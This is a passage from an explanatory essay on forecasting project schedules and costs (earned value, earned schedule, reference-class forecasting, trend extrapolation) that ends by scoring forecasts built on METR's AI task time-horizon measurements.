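3. Find past projects at a similar stage, work out what the same method would have predicted for them, and divide the time they actually took by the prediction.
4. Multiply the forecast by the middle ratio to get a median, and by a low and a high ratio to get a range.

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance of finishing before it and a 10% chance of finishing after it. A performance trend has no plan to compare with, so its range has to be based on how erratically the measure has moved in the past.

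### Earned value in one case

Marshall (2007), in *The Contribution of Earned Value Management to Project Success on Contracted Efforts*, gives an example of a project with a budget of 750 and five work packages. By now the team should have finished the first three packages, which were budgeted at 600. It has spent 550 and completed work budgeted at 405.

Someone who looked only at the spending might think the project was 73% complete (550 of 750) and running below budget (550 against 600). By earned value it is 54% complete. Two ratios describe its performance:

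cost performance index = earned value / actual cost = 405 / 550 = 0.74

schedule performance index = earned value / planned value = 405 / 600 = 0.68

Each unit of money has bought 0.74 units of planned work. If that continues, the whole project will cost 750 divided by the cost index, or about 1,019. (Marshall prints 1,013 because he rounds the index before dividing.)

This is one of several possible estimates. If the team did all the remaining work at its budgeted cost, the total would be 895. *Forecasting the final cost and schedule results* (Fleming and Koppelman, 1996) describes a more pessimistic formula that divides the remaining work by the product of the two indices, which gives about 1,244 here. Fleming and Koppelman reason that people who fall behind tend to pay for overtime and extra staff to catch up, which permanently lowers their cost efficiency.

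A forecaster can also calculate the cost index the team needs to finish within the official budget. The team has 200 left to spend on work budgeted at 345, so it would need an index of 1.73, more than twice its index so far. The US Navy's A-12 stealth bomber was in a similar position when it was 48% complete. Christensen and Heise's *Cost Performance Index Stability* gives its cost index as 0.76. Those two figures imply that it needed an index of about 1.4 on the remaining work to stay within budget. The Pentagon cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, when projected costs were $1 billion over the contract price.

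### Measuring the delay in time

Dividing the planned duration by the schedule index is an unreliable way to forecast the finish date. The index is earned value divided by planned value, both measured in money, and it improves near the end of a late project whatever the team does. Planned value stops growing on the planned finish date, while earned value keeps rising until it reaches the same total, so the index must end at 1. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) cites research by Walt Lipke showing that the index stops being useful when a contract is about two-thirds complete.

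Lipke's remedy, earned schedule, finds the point at which the plan called for the amount of work the team has now completed. Suppose Marshall's packages were planned to run one after another, each taking six months. The plan is then 30 months long, and today is month 18. Planned value was 300 at month 12 and 600 at month 18, so it should have reached 405, the value of the work completed so far, at month 14.1. The team has done 14.1 months of planned work in 18 months, which gives a time-based schedule index of 14.1/18, or 0.783. At that pace, the project will finish in month 38.3 (30/0.783).

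The next table continues the example at the same pace.

| Month | Planned value | Earned value | Ordinary schedule index | Time-based index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 600 | 405 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 700 | 613 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 750 | 692 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 36 | 750 | 735 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 38.3 | 750 | 750 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In month 36 the ordinary index is nearly perfect, although the project is already six months late.

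A constant-rate forecast from the same data is month 33.3, since the team has earned 22.5 units a month and has 345 left. Earned schedule gives a later date because the plan allows a full year for the last two packages, which are worth only 150 units. If the planners were right that those packages take a long time relative to their value, earned schedule is the better method. But errors in the plan also carry over into the forecast. ITER's plan allowed too little time for assembly, and every earned schedule forecast would have included that error.

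The method also assumes that the project will keep losing time. Fleming and Koppelman describe a two-year project that is 40% complete after one year, when it should be 50% complete. Their chart puts it about two and a half months behind schedule. If the cause of the delay is over, the project will finish two and a half months late. If the slow pace continues, it will finish more than six months late. The index is the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to ask what caused the delay.

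### Does performance at 20% complete fix the outcome?

For decades, American defence analysts have taught that a contract's cost index hardly changes after the work is 20% complete. If that were true, a forecaster could estimate the final cost very early. Fleming and Koppelman cite Pentagon studies of more than 700 contracts, which concluded that a contractor who is over budget at 15% complete will finish with an even larger percentage overrun.

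The earliest published evidence came from seven aircraft programmes. Petter and colleagues recount that Christensen and Payne (1992) applied two tests to them. The first required the highest and lowest values of the index from a given point onward to be less than 0.20 apart, and the programmes passed it from 20% complete. The second required the index to stay within 10% of its value at the chosen point, and they passed it only from 50% complete.

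Christensen and Heise then applied the first test to 155 contracts from 44 programmes that ran between 1971 and 1991. From 20% complete onward, 134 of the contracts (86%) passed. This result became the famous rule, but people often restated the range of 0.20 as "within 10%", which is much stricter. An index that falls from 0.95 to 0.76 passes the original test, even though the project's projected cost rises by a quarter.

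Even one of the original researchers overstated the result. In *EAC Evaluation Methods*, Christensen and Templin (2002) wrote that the range had been less than 0.20 for every contract in the 1993 study, but this was untrue for 21 of the 155. In their own study of 240 contracts, the index changed by an average of 0.067 to 0.117 after 20% complete, depending on the period. They treated an average below 0.10 as support for the rule. But a forecaster is usually concerned with only one contract, and many contracts can change by more than 0.10 even if the average change is smaller.

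Henderson and Zwikael (2008), in *Does project performance stability exist?*, challenged the rule with the cost indexes of 26 construction and information technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. The index often didn't settle until a project was more than 80% complete. These projects were small, which may have made them more erratic because a single bad task has more influence on the total. However, Henderson and Zwikael argued from an unpublished study that the rule failed for defence contracts too.

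Petter and colleagues resolved much of the dispute by applying the different tests to the same 209 large defence contracts. The table gives the share of contracts that passed from each stage onward. The last two columns use the stricter requirement that the index stay within 0.10 of its final value.

| Complete | Cost index, range under 0.20 | Cost index, within 0.10 of final | Time-based schedule index, within 0.10 of final |
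|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 58% |
| 35% | 91% | 67% | 66% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% | 70% |
| 65% | 98% | 86% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

The old result holds under the old definition. Under the stricter one, the rule holds for little more than half of contracts at 20% complete, and the share doesn't reach four-fifths until 55% complete.

Later studies compared projected with actual costs and also found that forecasts became stable late. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. A 1996 study by Christensen found that estimates based on the cost index came within 10% of the final cost when projects were about 50% complete. *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts* (2019) put that point at 55%. Vuu and colleagues found that it was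 about 70% for 27 development efforts that each lasted at least five years. The 70% figure is the most relevant to large science projects, which also take years to develop something new, but it comes from a small sample.

The point at which the cost performance index settles also varies between fields. In *Cost performance index stability*, Clayson, Thal and White (2018) studied 136 cleanups of polluted sites and found that the index settled after 41% of a project's duration.

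The evidence better supports the rule's other half, that costs usually get worse. Vuu and colleagues found that dividing the budget by the cost index underestimated the final cost for most of a project's life. Christensen and Templin found an exception in the 52 contracts that started after 1991, whose average cost index didn't worsen significantly after the work was 20% complete. They suggested that the A-12's cancellation had shocked managers into being more honest. But the index still worsened for development contracts in that group, so for new technology it is sensible to treat the index-based estimate as a minimum.

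### Why the index settles

Christensen and Heise acknowledged that the index becomes stable largely because it is cumulative. Each new month is a smaller part of the total, so it has less influence on the average. If a project completes a fraction p of its work at index a and the rest at index b, its final index is

1 / (p/a + (1 − p)/b)

Suppose the index has been 0.80 and then efficiency falls permanently to 0.60. If this happens when the work is 20% complete, the final index is 0.63. If it happens at 50%, the final index is 0.69, and at 80% it is 0.75. In the last case the index changes by only 0.05 and passes every test in the table, but the remaining work costs a third more than the forecaster expected.

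Indices for short periods don't benefit from this averaging. Christensen and Heise calculated the cost index separately for each three-month period. After the halfway point, 99% of the contracts had a stable cumulative index, but only 6% had a stable three-month one. Performance was still changing a lot, so a forecaster who wants to know whether a project is speeding up or slowing down should plot the recent periods separately.

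Even a stable cost index doesn't determine the finish date. *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* (Warburton, 2010) models a project in which a constant fraction of activities fail inspection and staff later repair them. The final cost depends on how many activities fail and how much each repair costs, but not on how long the repairs take. Two projects could therefore have the same final cost but finish months apart.

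The finish date also depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. A team can earn a lot of value on other tasks while one late task on the critical path delays the finish. In Petter and colleagues' data, the cost index had settled in four-fifths of contracts by the time they were 55% complete, but the time-based schedule index took until 75%.

All these studies also leave out some of the worst cases. Petter and colleagues excluded 165 contracts that had been rebaselined, about a fifth of their initial sample, because a new baseline restarts the figures. They kept only contracts that reached at least 85% completion, and Christensen and Templin required data from after the 80% point. The A-12 could not have qualified for either study. A project that looks stable at 30% completion may still be rebaselined or cancelled, and the stability percentages don't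 include that risk.

For Marshall's project, which is 54% complete, the defence record implies roughly a three-in-four chance that the final cost index will be within 0.10 of today's, which would put the final cost between about 900 and 1,180. This range is useful for a budget, but the forecaster still needs other evidence to estimate the date.

### Learning from other projects' delays

People tend to expect their own tasks to go better than similar tasks have gone before, a tendency Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days on average.

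The students had planned from the details of their own work, an approach Kahneman and Tversky call the inside view. To take the outside view, a forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past projects, lists the ratio of actual to predicted time for each, and adjusts the new forecast by those ratios.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, developed this into a method for public works. In 2004 he and the consultancy COWI used past overruns to write guidance for Britain's transport ministry. A rail project had to add 40% to its estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads, the additions were 15% and 32%. The forecaster doesn't need to know which problems will arise, because the percentages already reflect the unforeseen problems of past projects.

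Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Average cost overruns were 1% for solar power, 60% for aerospace and 120% for nuclear power stations. The spread suggests that the choice of reference class matters more than any general rule about big projects. These averages don't measure delays, and outsiders can't check how the projects were selected because the full database isn't public.

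Audits provide a smaller but more transparent reference class. GAO counted 14 years of delay across NASA's 18 projects in development, an average of about nine months each. Without Orion, NISAR and the low-boom aircraft, the average is less than four months. But some of the other 15 projects have barely started and haven't reached the stage at which Webb ran into trouble, so this record doesn't justify forecasting a four-month delay for a young project. A better class would be launched or cancelled projects, each compared with its forecast at the same stage.

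### Projects that never finished

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre particle accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had bored more than 22 kilometres of tunnel. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion. A forecaster could have used the tunnelling rate to estimate a plausible completion date, but tunnelling progress had little to do with whether Congress would keep funding the project.

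A reference class that includes only completed accelerators would leave this project out and make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose eight past projects finished, and their ratios of actual to predicted time were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.8. The median is 1.3. If two others were cancelled, they belong at the end of the list, with ratios treated as infinite. The median of all ten is then 1.5, and the cancellation rate is 20%.

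A forecast should include cancelled projects, because late and expensive projects are more likely to be cancelled. How to count them depends on the question. A forecast of when a machine will start operating should count them as never having started. If the question is how long the work would take with guaranteed funding, the forecaster can treat each one as an incomplete observation, since the work would have taken at least as long as the project lasted before it was cancelled.

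### Can a unique project have a fair comparison?

Managers of unusual projects often object that nothing comparable exists. No one had built a telescope like Webb before, for example, and its sunshield could tear, which is not a risk for a railway or a power station. A broad reference class contains many projects but may have little in common with the one being forecast, while a narrow class may have only two or three members. Forecasters can also choose the class that gives the answer they want.

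These difficulties are real, but they apply more to the cause of a delay than to its size. The low-boom aircraft, NISAR and Orion had little in common technically with Webb, yet Webb's ratio of 1.4 after its 2011 replan falls within their range of 1.3 to 2.3. Four projects don't prove much, but an uncommon design is a weak reason to expect a shorter delay than usual. If anything, the range should be wider for a project with no precedent, because its managers have less experience to plan from.

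The best way to choose a reference class is to group projects by features that affect delay, before looking at their outcomes. A one-of-a-kind machine that engineers can test only after assembly belongs with other such machines, whatever its scientific purpose, and not with a production line of identical magnets. If two reasonable classes give very different dates, the forecaster should widen the range to cover both.

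### How far ahead a trend can be extended

A performance trend needs a different kind of range, which we can derive in a few lines from Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift. Let μ be the steady yearly change in the logarithm of the measure, and K the standard deviation of the independent yearly shocks.

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Averaging m independent shocks gives an estimate with variance K²/m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the estimated change by τ and adds it to today's value. The error then has two parts:

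- The future shocks add up. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so together they have variance K²τ.
- The error in the estimated trend repeats every year. After τ years it is τ times as large, so its variance is τ² times K²/m.

The shocks that affected the past estimate are independent of the future ones, so the variances add:

error variance = K² (τ + τ²/m)

With ten past changes (m = 10), a forecast five years ahead has a variance of K² × (5 + 2.5), or 7.5K², and a standard deviation of about 2.7K. Ten years ahead, the variance is K² × (10 + 10), or 20K², and the standard deviation is about 4.5K. Doubling the horizon therefore increases the typical error by 63%. More history reduces only the second term in each sum, which comes from estimating the trend. Even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the ten-year error would still be about 3.2K.

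Dividing this by the yearly change gives the error in the date. The example is a hypothetical technology whose cost falls by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, or about 9.5%, with yearly shocks of 0.15. The last column uses 1.28 standard deviations on either side, which covers 80% of a normal distribution.

| Horizon | Standard deviation of log cost | Equivalent in years | 80% range in years |
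|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.41 | 4.1 | ± 5.3 |
| 10 years | 0.67 | 6.7 | ± 8.6 |

The five-year forecast is so uncertain that its range includes today, but this doesn't mean the technology has already reached the threshold. The range comes from dividing by the average slope, an approximation that works poorly when the error is as large as the horizon. A more accurate range would be shorter on the early side and longer on the late side, because a trend slower than estimated can take a very long time to reach the threshold.

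The uncertainty in the date depends mostly on the size of the shocks, K, relative to the trend's growth rate, μ. If a measure doubles every year, its logarithm rises by 0.69 a year. With the same shocks and ten years of data, the standard deviation of the forecast date is only about 0.6 years at a five-year horizon and 1.0 years at a ten-year horizon. A fast trend, if it continues, can therefore support a much more precise date than a slow one.

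Real errors are usually somewhat larger than this formula implies. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related, so Farmer and Lafond added correlated noise to their model. K is also an estimate, and with only ten changes, allowing for that widens an 80% range by about 8%. The formula describes ordinary variation around a trend that continues, so neither correction covers a plateau like the one in magnetic fusion or a sudden jump like NIF's in 2021.

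Some forecasters try to improve their predictions with experience curves, which use the learning formula that fitted the collider's magnets to predict costs from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared experience curves with time-based forecasts for 51 products and technologies and found that they performed similarly. Cumulative production of most of these products had grown at a fairly steady rate, which made it nearly equivalent to time as a predictor. When production grows at a constant rate, the two methods have the same error formula. The test also assumed that forecasters knew future production, which in practice they would have to predict too. Experience curves are more useful for estimating how costs would change if a government expanded production, provided that the production causes the lower costs.

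### A worked forecast

Marshall's project illustrates the whole procedure. It is in month 18 of a 30-month plan, so the official finish is 12 months away. Earned schedule puts the end of the planned work in month 38.3, or 20.3 months from now.

Suppose the five packages don't include joining the parts and testing the whole system. The forecaster finds that comparable systems typically needed six months for this, and adds six months to the estimate to get 26.3 months.

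Next, the forecaster finds 19 past projects that had reached about the same stage, repeats the calculation for each one, and divides the actual remaining time by the forecast. The forecaster then ranks these ratios from lowest to highest, putting the one cancelled project last because it never finished. If the new project is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps below, between and above the 19 ranked ratios. The second-lowest ratio therefore marks the 10th percentile, the tenth marks the median and the eighteenth marks the 90th percentile. All the figures for these past projects are invented.

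| Step | Calculation | Months from now |
|---|---|---|
| Official plan | 30 − 18 | 12 |
| Present pace, from earned schedule | 30 / 0.783 − 18 | 20.3 |
| With integration and testing | 20.3 + 6 | 26.3 |
| 10th percentile | 26.3 × 0.85 | 22 |
| Median | 26.3 × 1.15 | 30 |
| 90th percentile | 26.3 × 2.1 | 55 |

The forecaster predicts that the project will finish in about 30 months, with an 80% range of 22 to 55 months. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it, as it usually does for large projects. The forecaster should also mention the roughly 5% chance that the project will never finish, because a reader could easily assume that completion is certain.

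This calculation can easily count the same delay twice, so the ratios must come from the same kind of forecast as the one they correct. Ratios that compare actual times with official dates, like the four NASA ratios above, already include slow progress and forgotten testing, and the forecaster should apply them to the official 12 months instead of 26.3. The NASA ratios would then give 16 to 28 months, slightly less than the median here. That is reasonable because NASA had just revised those schedules and they included integration, whereas this plan is old and omits it.

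The forecaster should also test how much the date depends on the reported progress. If a tenth of the completed work has unnoticed faults, as in the rework cycle, the true earned value is about 365 instead of 405. The time-based index then falls to 0.74, and the planned work ends in month 40.6, more than two months later than the reported progress implies. The past projects probably had hidden faults too, so their ratios already allow for a normal amount. A further adjustment makes sense only if early tests are finding more faults than usual.

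The forecaster can check the forecast within six months. If the present pace continues, earned value will be about 613 in month 24. If it is 550 instead, the planned work would end in month 42.4 rather than 38.3, and the forecaster should move the median and look for the cause.

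## Extrapolating AI test results: the record so far

AI companies publish no schedule for when their systems will reach a given level of ability, so outsiders must forecast dates by extending a performance trend. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a research nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks the best AI systems can complete. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasts that extended the long-run trend have mostly been too low because the growth sped up. The measurements have also become much less precise because the best systems can now do most of METR's older tasks.

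### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system completes half the time.

METR starts by timing people on a suite of tasks. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the longest take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate.

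The AI system then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the task's length in minutes and p is the chance of success,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

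For example, *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), reports METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 137 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points imply that α is about 4.01 and β about 0.565. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

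METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were the best available when they came out. If the natural logarithm rises by b per month, the doubling time is ln 2 / b months. In March 2025, leading models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and estimated that models would reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

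People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, the people METR times are new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code.

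### Three doubling times

METR has since published two shorter doubling times. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at a little over four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. The November update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

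The table shows how much this choice matters. It starts from the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 5.1 doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | Months to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 35 | Late 2028 |
| 4 months | 48 hours | 20 | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours | 18 | May 2027 |

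The starting level matters less, although it is very uncertain. METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the level doubles every four months, the 167-hour task is 26 months away from the low end and 12 months away from the high end, instead of 20.

The next measurements were above all three lines. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with the 6.4, 7.7 and 8.1 hours predicted from the three doubling times. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The notice suggests that the model had passed that level. The three lines were then at about 9, 13 and 14 hours.

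In September METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked (METR, 2026). The judgement can't be placed on the curve because METR based it mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI test results before METR's trend existed. In a 2021 contest, they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

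METR's original trend was also too slow. Doubling every seven months would have taken the time horizon from 50 minutes in February 2025 to two hours by November, but Opus 4.5 had a horizon of almost five hours. METR estimates that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which implies a doubling time of three and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth may have sped up in 2024, and a forecaster who assumed faster growth on that basis would have come closer.

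Some people had considered even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but acknowledged that it hadn't arrived. He estimated the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, used METR's trend to predict that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Starting from GPT-5's result, models would reach eight hours in late August 2026 if the length doubled every seven months, and in April if it doubled every 135 days. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, if its point estimate is right.

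*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revises a forecast made seven weeks earlier. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She set her median above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because growth might have sped up. In March, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that the horizon would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To reach 100 hours from 12 in February, it would have to double about every 3.3 months. At METR's November rate, it would reach about 61 hours starting from Opus 4.5, or 82 starting from Opus 4.6. Her January range was therefore probably too low, and her March correction somewhat too high.

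| Forecast | Expected horizon | Outcome | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' trend | 2 hours in November 2025 | Almost 5 hours | 5 months ahead |
| Fast case described by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 12 hours in February 2026 | 6 months behind |
| Schrittwieser | 8 hours by mid-2026 | 12 hours in February 2026 | About 5 months ahead |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours in December 2026 | About 61 hours, from the trend | 5 months ahead |
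| Cotra, March | Over 100 hours in December 2026 | About 61 hours, from the trend | At least 3 months behind |

(Where no date is available for reaching the expected level, the last column converts the gap at one doubling every four months.)

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over most AI research within about two years. It predicted faster progress than occurred, at least for its first year. It projected a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. Commenters in tdo's thread put the best score at 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which is roughly half the expected gain. They also pointed out that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes.

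The forecasters later graded their own 2025 predictions and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three. But by November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI's acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

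### Saturation and new versions of the test

Recent forecasts are hard to score because METR's task suite is close to saturation. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates, so the model could have been behind the trend or far ahead of it.

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. Cotra reports that the suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR calculates the interval by drawing many random samples of tasks and refitting the curve each time. If a sample contains few of the tasks the model failed, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.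 The lengths of the longest tasks are also more likely to have been guessed instead of measured.

Adding harder tasks solves this problem but can change the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its suite. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A five-month doubling time under the old version would therefore become about four months under the new one, without any change in the systems. Some of the acceleration METR reported in January 2026 may have come from the new tasks, but it could still be real, since the new suite has more long tasks and may be the better measure. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

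Another way around saturation is to join many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is larger for tests whose questions are all about equally hard. Easy tests separate the old models and hard tests separate the new ones. Models that took both kinds connect the two, so the series can continue after any one test saturates. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, and by that formula the horizon was doubling about every four months.

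Longer tasks may also measure something different. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but Cotra points out that a team can usually split up a month of software work. If AI systems become reliable on tasks of about 80 hours, a group of them might complete much longer projects by dividing the work, even though none could reliably do so alone. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

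### Other curves through the same points

METR says it does not fit an S-curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that growth had already begun to slow, with the turning point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

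This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits logarithms. A 10% error on GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, but a tenfold error on a model from 2019 is only seconds. The S-curve therefore had to fit the latest models well, while its fit to earlier ones hardly mattered. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair, and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

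The curve was already wrong when the paper appeared. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which here fell around June 2025. The best horizons at that time were between an hour and a half and two hours, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached almost five hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for training them to reason through a problem before answering, which began in 2024. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. No plateau has appeared so far. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward in September and reported a shorter doubling time in November. A few months is a short test, but the predicted slowdown should have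 begun by then. Ge and colleagues could still be right about the broader point that growth depends on a series of breakthroughs and will continue only as long as researchers keep making them.

Other analysts have found curves that rise faster than an exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reports that several curve shapes fit the same data points. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The length of the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as those testers doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure can rise very quickly if the model and human success curves are nearly parallel, because a small improvement by the model then moves their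 crossing point a long way. The measure also depends on why people failed: 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and METR says people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

### What the reanalyses changed

Statisticians have revised METR's horizon estimates for individual AI systems much more than its estimate of the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in October. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. The reanalysis instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

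Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the curves predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may include another flat stretch, or a steep one. In a flat stretch, the horizon could grow quickly with little improvement in the systems, and in a steep one it could stall while the systems kept improving.

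In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times that METR uses as task lengths. METR treats each length as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for errors in these lengths in various ways changed the horizon's doubling time by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

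These errors have a limited effect on forecast dates. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a date by about four months. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter, enough to move a date by a little over a month.

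*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims the largest error, that METR's method overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model that does well on a typical one-hour task may still fail many of the harder ones, so it reaches 80% overall only on much shorter tasks. Even so, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress.

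An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real growth would be faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. METR has a similar worry about the longest tasks, since most of them have no human times.

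### What drives the trend

METR's plot has time on its horizontal axis, but AI systems improve because companies use more computing power, better training methods and better data. The line stays straight only while these together improve the systems at a steady rate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

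Outsiders can't easily check this account. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both a public estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a computation estimate. A forecaster who attributes the whole trend to larger training runs and predicts its end from the supply of chips may be wrong about the cause.

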